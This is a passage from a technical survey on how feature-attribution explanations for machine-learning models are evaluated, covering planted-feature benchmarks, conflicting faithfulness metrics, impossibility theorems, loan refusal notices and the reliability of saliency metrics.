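Here $s_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ and $D$ is the number of features. For an unaltered image, $F$ is the place where the watermark would have been, because the network may recognise the negative class by the watermark's absence. Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier tests often missed this possibility and could therefore reject correct attributions.

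They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, namely watermarks, blurring, noise, and changes of brightness or hue. Accuracy exceeded 95 per cent in 70 per cent of the runs. The score for these networks should have been close to 100 per cent, but no explanation method consistently came close. SHAP did best, averaging 69 per cent when the region covered 40 per cent of the image, where a map that spread its attribution evenly would have scored 40 per cent. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, and their success varied with the kind of alteration.

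Zhou and colleagues applied the same design to text. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. Networks learned the rule with more than 97 per cent accuracy. They then examined attention weights, which determine how much each word's position contributes to the network's summary of the review, and which some people read as attributions. The articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words in the first run and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Their average share of attention over 11 runs was 10.3 per cent. This network mixes information from the whole review into every position, so a neighbouring word's position can carry information about an article. The result counts against treating the weight at a position as the importance of the word there.

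For photographs, it is harder to tell whether the explanation method is wrong. Zhou and colleagues argue that features other than the planted one can account for no more than the remaining 5 per cent of errors. This holds for the label but not for the class score, which many methods explain. Suppose the watermark moves the score by 7 in the right direction, and the bird's plumage moves it by 3 in either direction. The network always gives the right label, yet a faithful attribution assigns 30 per cent to the plumage. SHAP's 69 per cent could therefore be an error, or it could accurately describe a network that the bird still influences. Recording how the score responds when the bird is changed and the watermark is kept would help to show which.

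The answer also becomes less exact as the data become more natural. If each image keeps its original label with probability $r$, where $r$ is at least one half, the bird regains some predictive value. Zhou and colleagues calculate from Shapley values that an almost perfect network should then give the altered region a share of at least $1.5 - r$. Any share above this minimum is acceptable, and the minimum falls from 100 per cent when the labels are random to 70 per cent at $r = 0.8$ and 50 per cent when all the original labels are intact.

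### Images generated from a rule

Kim and colleagues generated both the images and the labels. Their images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. These can appear in 12 combinations. They used seven labelling rules, ranging from simple ones, such as "1 if the large box is present", to rules that involve several objects, such as "1 if both boxes are present". After training, they tested the network on new images of each combination, including pairs that differed in only one object, to confirm that it had learned the rule.

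The test scored ten leading explanation methods by the share of attribution on the relevant objects and the share on the irrelevant ones. A method succeeded if more than half of its attribution was on the relevant objects. For the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the older deconvolution method did not. For the complex rules, only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination, and only for the rule about both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so users could not tell from its maps which rule the network followed.

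Part of the gap between methods probably comes from the black background. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a black starting image give black pixels an attribution of exactly zero, so they can't lose points there, while the four weak methods can. When Kim and colleagues used photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds, every method scored far below the threshold in its worst cases, even for simple rules.

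Knowing the rule doesn't always determine the right attribution either. In one of the complex rules, the label depends on the small box if the large box is present, and on the letter if it is absent. An image with the large box, an A and no small box therefore has the label 0. According to Kim and colleagues, a good map for this image highlights the large box and avoids the letter. But removing the large box leaves the label at 0, because the label then depends on the letter, and an A also gives 0. Removing the A doesn't change the label either. Only adding the small box would. The large box is the right answer if the map should follow the steps of the rule, but if it should highlight objects whose removal would change the label, it should highlight nothing.

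Recent benchmarks make similar choices. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books. It uses different backgrounds for training and testing, so a network with high accuracy is unlikely to rely on the background. It then treats the shape as the right answer. However, a network might distinguish a triangle from a circle by a single corner, and a faithful map would then cover little of the shape. Tjoa and Guan generated pictures of cells and tried to avoid this problem by marking the distinguishing parts separately from the rest of the cell, but they admit that there may be no unique way to do so.

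For tabular data, *AGOP-IxG* calculates the right attributions from the formula that generated the labels. In its linear dataset, 5 of 20 features matter, and the importance of feature $j$ for class $c$ is proportional to $|W_{c,j}(x_j - \bar{x}_j)|$, where $W_{c,j}$ is the feature's weight and $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average value. Apart from sign and scale, Integrated Gradients gives the same result for a linear model when the average is the replacement value, so these attributions already depend on a choice of explanation method. They also describe the formula rather than the trained network, which classified about 92 per cent of test cases correctly. The benchmark leaves out the misclassified cases, but a network can classify a case correctly without using the features as the formula does.

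*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises benchmarks that define the right answer independently of the model. It describes an alternative in which researchers alter parts of an image and derive each part's importance from the change in the model's predictions. This ties the right answer to the model, but it effectively makes occlusion the standard, so it will tend to favour methods that work the same way.

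### Redundant evidence and several right answers

Some of the clearest examples of a faulty answer key come from graph neural networks, which process items and the connections between them, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A common benchmark plants a small pattern in a random graph and expects the explanation method to find it. One such pattern is the "house", a triangle on top of a square. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, argue that this comparison can be unfair to a faithful method. Chaszczewicz summarises four reasons:

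- The network may predict class 0 by default and look only for the pattern of class 1. It then makes no use of the pattern planted for class 0.
- Part of a pattern may be enough to identify the class, so a faithful explanation need not include all of it.
- A trivial procedure, such as choosing the nearest neighbours, may find the pattern without using the network.
- The network may have learned the task badly, in which case the explanation method gets the blame for the network's failure.

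The house shows how redundancy produces several right answers. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that the square alone or the triangle alone predicted the class almost as well as the complete house. Two networks could therefore be equally accurate while one relied on the square and the other on the triangle. A method that correctly reported what each network used would score low on both, because the expected answer is the complete house. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) found that a random choice of nodes or connections can recover the expected answer in some existing datasets, so a high score may also be weak evidence that an explanation is correct.

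Removing one pattern doesn't reveal its importance if another is enough to identify the class, as with the boat's hull and sail. Faber and colleagues built three new benchmarks to avoid these problems, but no explanation method succeeded on all three.

### Why correlated features can require a tie

Two correlated features are also redundant, because each contains some of the information in the other. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that a ranking of such features cannot have three desirable properties at once. They write $\varphi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$ across a whole dataset, such as its average absolute SHAP value. The properties are:

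- Faithful: $j$ ranks above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that the training procedure can produce.
- Complete: for every pair, one feature ranks above the other, so there are no ties. Other theorems use "complete" for attributions that add up to the change in output.

The proof assumes what Caraker and colleagues call the Rashomon property. For any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which $j$ is more important and another in which $k$ is. A complete ranking must put one of them first, say $j$. Stability requires the same order for both models, but faithfulness to the second model requires $k$ first, which is a contradiction. A computer has checked the proof.

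Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption for features that are interchangeable in the data, when training involves chance and has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone is not enough, because if one feature is always much more informative than the other, every model may rank it first. The result also does not apply to a deterministic procedure that yields only one model. Still, Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

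A tie can be the correct ranking, for example when two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ always have the same value. The models $f = 2x_1$ and $f' = 2x_2$ then make identical predictions. Measured by the weights, the importances are $(2, 0)$ for $f$ and $(0, 2)$ for $f'$, so the faithful rankings are opposite. Swapping the two columns would not change the dataset, so the data give no reason to favour either feature. If training produces both models equally often, the average importance is $(1, 1)$. The two features therefore matter equally on average across models trained on these data, and any strict order would be arbitrary.

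The tie is wrong for someone who has to explain the single model $f$, because $f$ uses $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. That difference would matter if the two columns ever stopped matching. By the definition above, a tie is not faithful to either model, so faithfulness and stability conflict even when completeness is not required. The three-way trade-off holds only under a slightly weaker definition, in which a faithful ranking may tie two features but never reverses the model's order.

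Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances over about 25 models. A finite sample rarely gives an exact tie. With the duplicate features, for example, 25 models could split 14 to 11, which gives averages of 1.12 and 0.88. They therefore divide the average difference by its standard error and treat a pair as unstable if the result is below 1.96. The result here is about 0.6. A result below 1.96 can mean that the features are truly interchangeable or that there are too few models to detect a real difference, so a pair that appears tied in this test may not be tied in the theorem's sense.

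The theorem takes the importances as given and does not show whether SHAP or any other method measures them correctly. But it does affect tests with a known answer. If a benchmark generates its labels from $x_1$ but also includes a copy, $x_2$, a network may learn to use $x_2$ instead, and a faithful attribution will then get the worst possible score.

### From planted features to natural ones

Yang and Kim concede that success on their images does not guarantee correct attributions on real ones, but argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Kim and colleagues similarly regard their scores as a rough "optimistic upper bound". Scores fell with stadium backgrounds, which supports this view. The bound is not strict, though, because features peculiar to the artificial images, such as a default class or a large black background, can also make a method fail.

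Results do not always transfer, even from one planted feature to another. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a method that found watermarks could still miss other alterations. SHAP also gave more attribution to watermarks that were easier to see, although people most need help with cues they would otherwise overlook. Rankings of methods can also change between artificial and real data. Chaszczewicz reports that SubgraphX, which is designed for graphs, performed best on the artificial graphs in *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks*, but that gradient methods performed best on three real datasets.

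Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining a real model, developers train other models that must use a known feature and check whether the explanation method finds it. This test is most informative when the planted feature resembles the one they suspect the real model uses, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. It offers much less assurance about features nobody suspects, because developers don't know what to plant.

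## Faithfulness metrics that test different claims

When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers can still compare an explanation with the model's responses to altered inputs, but they must first decide what the explanation means. A list of important words could mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words alone would be enough to produce it. Four common metrics each test a different claim of this kind, so they can rank the same explanations differently even when calculated exactly.

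### Four metrics

Some explanations select features without giving them numbers. Researchers call such a selection a rationale. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for text models, proposed two metrics for rationales:

$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^{R}), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Here $s$ is the model's probability for the class it predicted from the full text $x$. The text $x^{R}$ contains only the words in the rationale $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ contains all the others. Sufficiency tests the claim that the selected words are enough to support the prediction. Keeping only these words should lower the probability very little, so a low score is good. Comprehensiveness tests the claim that the prediction depends on the selected words. Removing them should lower the probability a lot, so a high score is good.

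The other two metrics need an attribution $\phi$. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness correlation as

$$\underset{S}{\text{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S}\phi_i,\; s(x) - s(x^{\setminus S})\right)$$

where $S$ ranges over sets of features of one fixed size, and $x^{\setminus S}$ is the input with replacement values for the features in $S$. The claim is that the output falls further when the replaced features have a larger total attribution. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged.

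Infidelity, from Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, tests a stricter claim, that the attributions predict the size of the change in the output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_i I_i\,\phi_i - \Delta_I\Big)^2\Big], \qquad \Delta_I = s(x) - s(x - I)$$

$I$ is a random change subtracted from the input. The sum is the drop in output predicted from the attributions, and $\Delta_I$ is the actual drop. A lower score is better. Doubling every attribution can turn a perfect score into a poor one.

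### An example with three features

Suppose a model's score is 0.1, plus 0.5 if feature A, feature B or both are present, plus 0.3 if feature C is present. The full input, which has all three features, scores 0.9.

| Explanation | Score with only these features | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
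| {B} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| {C} | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| {A, B} | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| {A, C} | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

{A} scores better than {C} on sufficiency but worse on comprehensiveness, and both results describe the model correctly. A alone supports more of the score than C alone, but the model doesn't need A as long as B is present. The metrics still conflict for longer explanations, since {A, C} is the best pair for sufficiency and {A, B} is the best for comprehensiveness. Both metrics score {A} and {B} equally because the two features affect the model's output in the same way.

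An attribution metric can reverse its ranking of two attributions when it removes features together instead of one at a time. The Shapley values in this example are 0.25 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.3 for C. A second attribution gives 0 to A and B and 0.3 to C. If infidelity removes one feature at a time, the score falls by 0, 0 and 0.3, so the second attribution has a perfect infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values have 0.04. If infidelity removes all three features at once, the score falls by 0.8, which is the sum of the Shapley values, so they have an infidelity of 0 and the second attribution has 0.25.

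Faithfulness correlation depends just as strongly on the size of the sets. For the Shapley values it is 1 when each set has one feature and −1 when each has two. Removing A and B lowers the output by 0.5, compared with 0.3 for A and C or for B and C, yet A and B have the smallest total attribution of the three pairs. Any attribution that gives A and B equal values and C a different one gets 1 at one size and −1 at the other. The correlations are this extreme because there are only three sets of each size, and a real input would give milder ones. But Bhatt and colleagues fix the size before drawing any sets, so anyone using the metric has to choose one.

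Yeh and colleagues prove that the choice of perturbation $I$ determines which attribution has the lowest infidelity. In some rows of the table, the result holds after multiplying the attribution by the input or by the size of the change.

| Change to the input | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features move to their replacement values together | Any that adds up to the change in output, such as Integrated Gradients |
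| One feature changes very slightly | Gradient |
| One feature becomes zero | Occlusion of single features |
| Random sets of features become zero, with weights from game theory | Shapley values |

They present this as a way to unify existing methods. It also means that choosing how to change the input may decide which method wins, much as choosing the replacement value does in a deletion test on a linear model.

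Reversals also occur on real text. DeYoung and colleagues compared the gradient with attention weights on seven datasets, averaging each metric over five rationale lengths. On five of the seven, the gradient was better on comprehensiveness and attention was better on sufficiency. Many of the margins were small. On film reviews, for example, comprehensiveness was 0.142 for the gradient and 0.129 for attention, and sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.112 for the gradient and 0.097 for attention. LIME was best on both metrics on six datasets and the gradient was best on both on the seventh, so the reversal did not affect first place. On a fact-checking dataset, attention had the same sufficiency as a random order of words, 0.122, so its lead over the gradient there is little evidence in its favour.

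DeYoung and colleagues consider how to measure faithfulness an open question and do not prioritize any one metric. Their benchmark also scores rationales by how well they match words that people marked, but *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) points out that rationales resembling human choices need not score well on sufficiency or comprehensiveness.

### Why the metrics disagree

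*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) observes that researchers formalise faithfulness in many ways, although most definitions for attributions measure how the output changes when important inputs change. Shanklin and colleagues describe these differences more exactly. They break an evaluation into three components:

- the comparisons, meaning the altered inputs on which the evaluation runs the model
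- a rule for assessing the model's response to each altered input
- a way of combining the assessments, such as an average or a correlation

They rebuild eight existing criteria from these components and require each rebuilt version to rank every pair of explanations the same way the original does. The criteria fall into three families.

| What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Criteria |
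|---|---|
| Attributions match or track the changes in output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Disturbing the identified features changes the output | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, prediction gap on important features |
| The identified features keep the output high, or disturbing the others changes little | Sufficiency, insertion score, prediction gap on unimportant features |

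Criteria within a family can disagree. The two prediction gaps add random noise to features and measure the absolute change in output, while comprehensiveness depends on the direction of the change. If disturbing a word raises the score by 0.2, the increase is evidence of the word's importance under the prediction gap but lowers comprehensiveness by 0.2.

Shanklin and colleagues also construct a four-feature model and three attributions for it, each of which scores best on a different metric. One attribution has an infidelity of 0, compared with 25.5 and 28 for the others, but it has the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

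They conclude that the faithfulness requirement is incompletely specified. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a rationale or an attribution doesn't make one on its own. Someone has to decide whether {A} means "A is enough" or "the model needs A", and the decision should depend on how people will use the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier called the requirement "vague and incomplete", and proposed completing it with the causal story people read into an explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* takes a similar view of the explanation methods themselves, and considers it usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct.

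Noise explains only part of the disagreement between the metrics. Bhatt and colleagues, for instance, warn that their estimate may be inaccurate because they sample only some of the possible sets. But the metrics also disagree in the example with A, B and C, which involves no sampling or measurement error. They therefore can't just be noisy measurements of a single quantity, and better measurement alone wouldn't make them agree.

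Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement values can be either a measurement detail or part of the claim being tested. If researchers agree that they want to know how a classifier responds when it has no information about part of an image, grey and blurred patches are two imperfect ways of measuring the same thing. But in a loan decision, the reference applicant is part of the claim, because choosing a different one changes what the explanation means.

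The other rival explanation is that researchers hold different concepts of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues reply that all eight criteria share a standard, since each compares a claim with the model's outputs. But the criteria share this standard partly because Shanklin and colleagues included only those that use the outputs of one fixed model, which excludes Remove and Retrain and any inspection of the model's inner workings.

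The tie between {A} and {B} shows why the excluded criteria matter. One program might look for A first and check for B only if A is missing, while another looks for B first. Both give the same output for every input, so no metric based on outputs can distinguish them. The tie is correct for someone who wants to know about outputs, but the metric fails someone who wants the explanation to follow the computation, because {A} is then right for one program and {B} for the other. The account by Shanklin and colleagues explains the disagreement among their eight criteria well, but differences of concept remain a good explanation for some disputes in the wider field. Shanklin and colleagues do not treat the three accounts as mutually exclusive.

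Researchers often evaluate faithfulness without stating which claim they are testing. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness but only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve, so at least 45 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness without such a definition. These figures are approximate because a language model classified the papers, and it agreed with the researchers on 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44 per cent said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge.

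### Reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their approach on the notices that US lenders must send to rejected applicants. Official guidance requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" but does not prescribe a method for choosing them.

Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues proposed at the bank Wells Fargo. The procedure groups related inputs into factors, such as credit history, and compares the applicant with a reference profile that the bank would approve. Shapley values then divide the difference in predicted risk among the factors, and a notice to the applicant names the factors with the largest shares. They prove that the procedure ranks notices of a given length exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation does, so they can examine the choices in the procedure as choices in a metric.

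There are good reasons to choose a reference profile close to the approval threshold in this setting. The notice has to explain why the bank refused the loan instead of approving it, and it is supposed to help applicants see where they fell short. One method in the official guidance compares applicants with others who scored at or slightly above the passing mark. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every input. With that profile, a notice could name a factor on which the applicant was good enough for approval but not outstanding.

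How to treat factors that act together remains open. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally between the interacting factors, giving each 2, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the bank's figure for credit use was wrong, an applicant who read the notice would have no reason to check it.

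Sufficiency and comprehensiveness lead to different notices here. Late payments and inquiries alone account for 5.5 points, more than any other pair alone, so the notice listing them is best on sufficiency. Removing them lowers the score by 5.5 points, while removing late payments and high credit use lowers it by 7, so a notice listing that pair is better on comprehensiveness.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always work. Suppose a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one changes nothing, just as removing A changes nothing while B is present, so neither factor would appear in the notice. The law does not resolve this, because a lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant.

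Shanklin and colleagues leave the assessment rule and the method of combining assessments for later work. The setting of their only case study therefore justifies only part of one of the three components. This supports their view that a use can narrow the choice of metric, but it doesn't yet show that a use can fully determine that choice.

### Questions that some attributions cannot answer

An attribution may be unable to answer even a precise question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers questions about how a model's output changes when one feature changes near its current value. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether a higher income would help, and a doctor might ask whether a model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray.

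Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Here, a method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the reference inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

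A model with one feature shows the problem. Let the feature's value be 2 and its reference value 0, and consider two models:

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 1 \\ 3 - x & \text{if } x > 1 \end{cases}$$

Both models give 0 at the reference value and 1 at the actual value, so any complete method must assign an attribution of 1 in both cases. But a small increase in the feature raises the output of $f_1$ and lowers that of $f_2$. Someone who sees only the attribution can't tell which way to change the feature to raise the output.

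This attribution also predicts the change between 2 and 0 exactly, so its infidelity for that change is zero. An attribution can therefore score perfectly on one claim while providing no information about another.

The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a user reads an attribution and decides whether the output would rise or fall. Let specificity be the user's lowest chance of being right for any model whose output rises, and sensitivity the lowest chance for any model whose output falls. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

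$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "rise" scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee a better combination than these. The same limit applies to deciding whether a feature affects the output at all.

The theorem needs two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around its present value and some of the reference values lie outside the range the question is about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy the second assumption if they use ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. Linear models do not satisfy it, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients answer such questions correctly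 for them.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that SHAP and Integrated Gradients have the properties they are supposed to have, and show that these properties are not enough to answer certain questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* instead describes their result as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That would be a different kind of theorem, closer to the one by Caraker and colleagues on correlated features.

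The theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about networks trained on real data, because the guarantee has to hold for every model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two further results on this. One concerns models of the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. They state that the attribution at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for at least a quarter of these models if the average of $x^n$ over the reference values is between one half and one. This condition is not enough, because it holds when $n = 2$ and the reference value is always 0.9, but the sign is then wrong for only about 1 per cent of models. The result is correct if the reference values also average zero.

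For the other result, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether one could tell from attributions which way to change a feature and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. On the five tabular datasets, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing, but each test there concerned a single pixel, so the results are weak evidence about larger regions such as a watermark.

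The gradient has the advantage of not depending on a distant reference value. It gives the correct answer if the change is small enough, but how small depends on the model, since a function can be flat at one point and steep right beside it. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out what a user has to know about the model beforehand. They call an explanation informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the user couldn't rule out from the model's output for this input alone.

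By this definition, gradients are uninformative if we know only that the model is differentiable, even if we also know a limit on its slope. They become informative if we also know a limit on how quickly the slope can change. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth and informative for trees with a known maximum depth. An explanation only has to rule out a single pattern in a tiny region to be informative, but some faithful explanations don't do even that. As Günther and colleagues point out, an explanation that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but tells the user nothing new.

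### Fixing the question first

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a question, then running the model on inputs that answer it. To find out whether a model reacts to a feature, a user can try random values of that feature within the relevant range and see whether the output changes. An insensitive model's output won't change, so the test gives no false alarms, and the chance of missing a real reaction shrinks with every trial.

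This can take many runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten watermark pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input. It takes about 20,000 runs to detect, with a success rate above 90 per cent, whether a 5 per cent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. For a single pixel, five runs would be enough, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. The calculation also requires a limit on how fast the output can change, which users of an ordinary neural network may not know.

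One difficulty with deletion is that it can produce unusual inputs. This is not a problem when someone asks what the model would do with a specific altered input. If an applicant asks what would happen with a higher income, the answer is the model's output for that income, even if the altered application is unusual. But a developer who wants to know why the model refused the original application still has to choose what to compare it with.

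## Scores that fail to separate explanation methods

Metrics that test different claims can contradict each other, but even a single metric may not settle which of two explanation methods is better. Suppose methods A and B average 0.30 and 0.28 over 10,000 images, on a metric where higher is better. Each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and the two sets of scores are independent. The standard error of the difference, which measures its uncertainty, is

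$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2 + 0.25^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.0035$$

The difference of 0.02 is about 5.7 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the scores are normally distributed, A beats B on a new image only about 52 per cent of the time. Testing more images would make the average more certain but would not change the 52 per cent.

In practice, both methods explain the same images, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. With a correlation of 0.9, A would beat B on about 57 per cent of images. A method can also have the better average and still lose on most images. For example, A has the better average if it scores 0.5 higher than B on 10 images out of 100 and 0.02 lower on the other 90.

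### How consistently a metric ranks the methods

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed the concepts of validity and reliability from psychological testing. A metric is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. A metric must be reliable to be valid, but it can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. They checked reliability because nobody has the correct attributions needed to check validity.

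The experiment applied four explanation methods to one network's output for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 86 per cent of which the network classified correctly. The methods were the size of the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks) and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score backwards through the network and produces no negative attributions. An edge detector served as a control.

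Two of the three metrics were the area over the perturbation curve for the two removal orders, with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed. The other, which they call faithfulness, replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the pixels' attributions with the resulting falls in output. Tomsett and colleagues calculated every metric with two replacement values, the dataset's average colour and random colours. They then examined three kinds of reliability:

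- Inter-rater reliability is high if a metric ranks the explanation methods in the same order on every image. Each image acts like an examiner who marks the same set of candidates.
- Inter-method reliability is high if the scores of different explanation methods rise and fall together from image to image.
- Internal consistency is high if different metrics agree about which of a method's maps are good.

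For inter-rater reliability they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the images' rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. With many images and no ties, alpha is close to the average rank correlation between two images' rankings. If there are only two methods and the better one wins on a share $p$ of the images, alpha is about $(2p-1)^2$. In the opening example, where $p$ is 0.52, it is only about 0.002. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable, and with two methods, reaching 0.65 would require the better one to win on about 90 per cent of images.

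The table gives alpha for the three metrics, with 100 pixels removed for the two perturbation curves.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Average colour, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

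The highest alpha in the study was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked low on most images when the most relevant pixels were removed first, which raised the agreement between images. Without the edge detector, alpha falls to 0.37. A high alpha can therefore reflect consistent rankings of an obviously poor control, even if the rankings of the real methods vary between images.

The average scores were not much more helpful. When the most relevant pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour, gradient times input did best, and the gradient and deep Taylor decomposition were indistinguishable. With random colours, DeepSHAP did best and the gradient beat deep Taylor decomposition. Removing the least relevant pixels first gave the same ranking for both replacements, but reversed the ranking from the other order, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing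 best and gradient times input worst.

Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. The first is that replacing the pixels along an edge with the average colour changes the edge's contrast but leaves it visible, so edge-like maps score worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first. These maps also rank large plain areas last, and replacing those areas removes little evidence, so the maps score better when the least relevant pixels are removed first. The second reason is that gradient times input and DeepSHAP produce negative attributions, so removing the least relevant pixels first removes the supposed evidence against the class. This should raise the network's confidence, but that was already above 99 per cent on 59 per cent of the images and had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where confidence was 80 per cent or less, both methods did better than a random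 order.

The mean faithfulness correlations were close to zero for every explanation method. The attributions may all have been poor, or replacing one pixel in 1,024 may affect the output so little that the correlations are mostly noise.

Tomsett and colleagues warn against generalising from one model and one dataset. Their results show that such metrics can be unreliable, but not that they always are. A low alpha also does not prove that a metric is noisy, because one explanation method may really be better for some images and worse for others.

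Repeating a measurement on the same image can separate these possibilities. In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) calculated a metric called Sensitivity-n 100 times for each of 256 images. The metric removes random sets of pixels and correlates their total attribution with the fall in the model's output. On large photographs, the random choice of what to remove caused a much larger share of the variation in scores when they removed individual pixels than when they removed whole segments of the image. The segment version also had a higher alpha on these photographs, so noise probably explains some of the original metric's inconsistency.

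### Agreement across images is not agreement about methods

Studies seem to disagree about how much a metric's settings matter. Picard and colleagues found that deletion rankings depend heavily on the replacement value. But *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Vandersmissen and Oramas, 2023) reports correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between four versions of deletion and concludes that the settings have only a limited effect on rankings. Gevaert and colleagues report correlations of 0.75 to 0.87 for three replacement values on ImageNet and call the versions largely redundant.

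The studies measured different things. Vandersmissen and Oramas, like Gevaert and colleagues, correlated the scores of a single explanation method across images, which does not show whether the methods keep their order. Suppose method A's deletion scores on three images, where lower is better, are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with black as the replacement value, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with noise. Method B scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 with black, and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with noise. Each method's scores with black and with noise are perfectly correlated, yet A is better than B on every image with black and worse on every image with noise.

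Correlations across images can also exaggerate a conflict between metrics. Vandersmissen and Oramas found that maps with good insertion scores tended to have poor deletion scores, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.72, and inferred that the two metrics define a good explanation in opposing ways. But when the network classifies an image very confidently, its output may stay high throughout both procedures. This improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score, so differences between images could produce a negative correlation even if both metrics ranked the methods identically.

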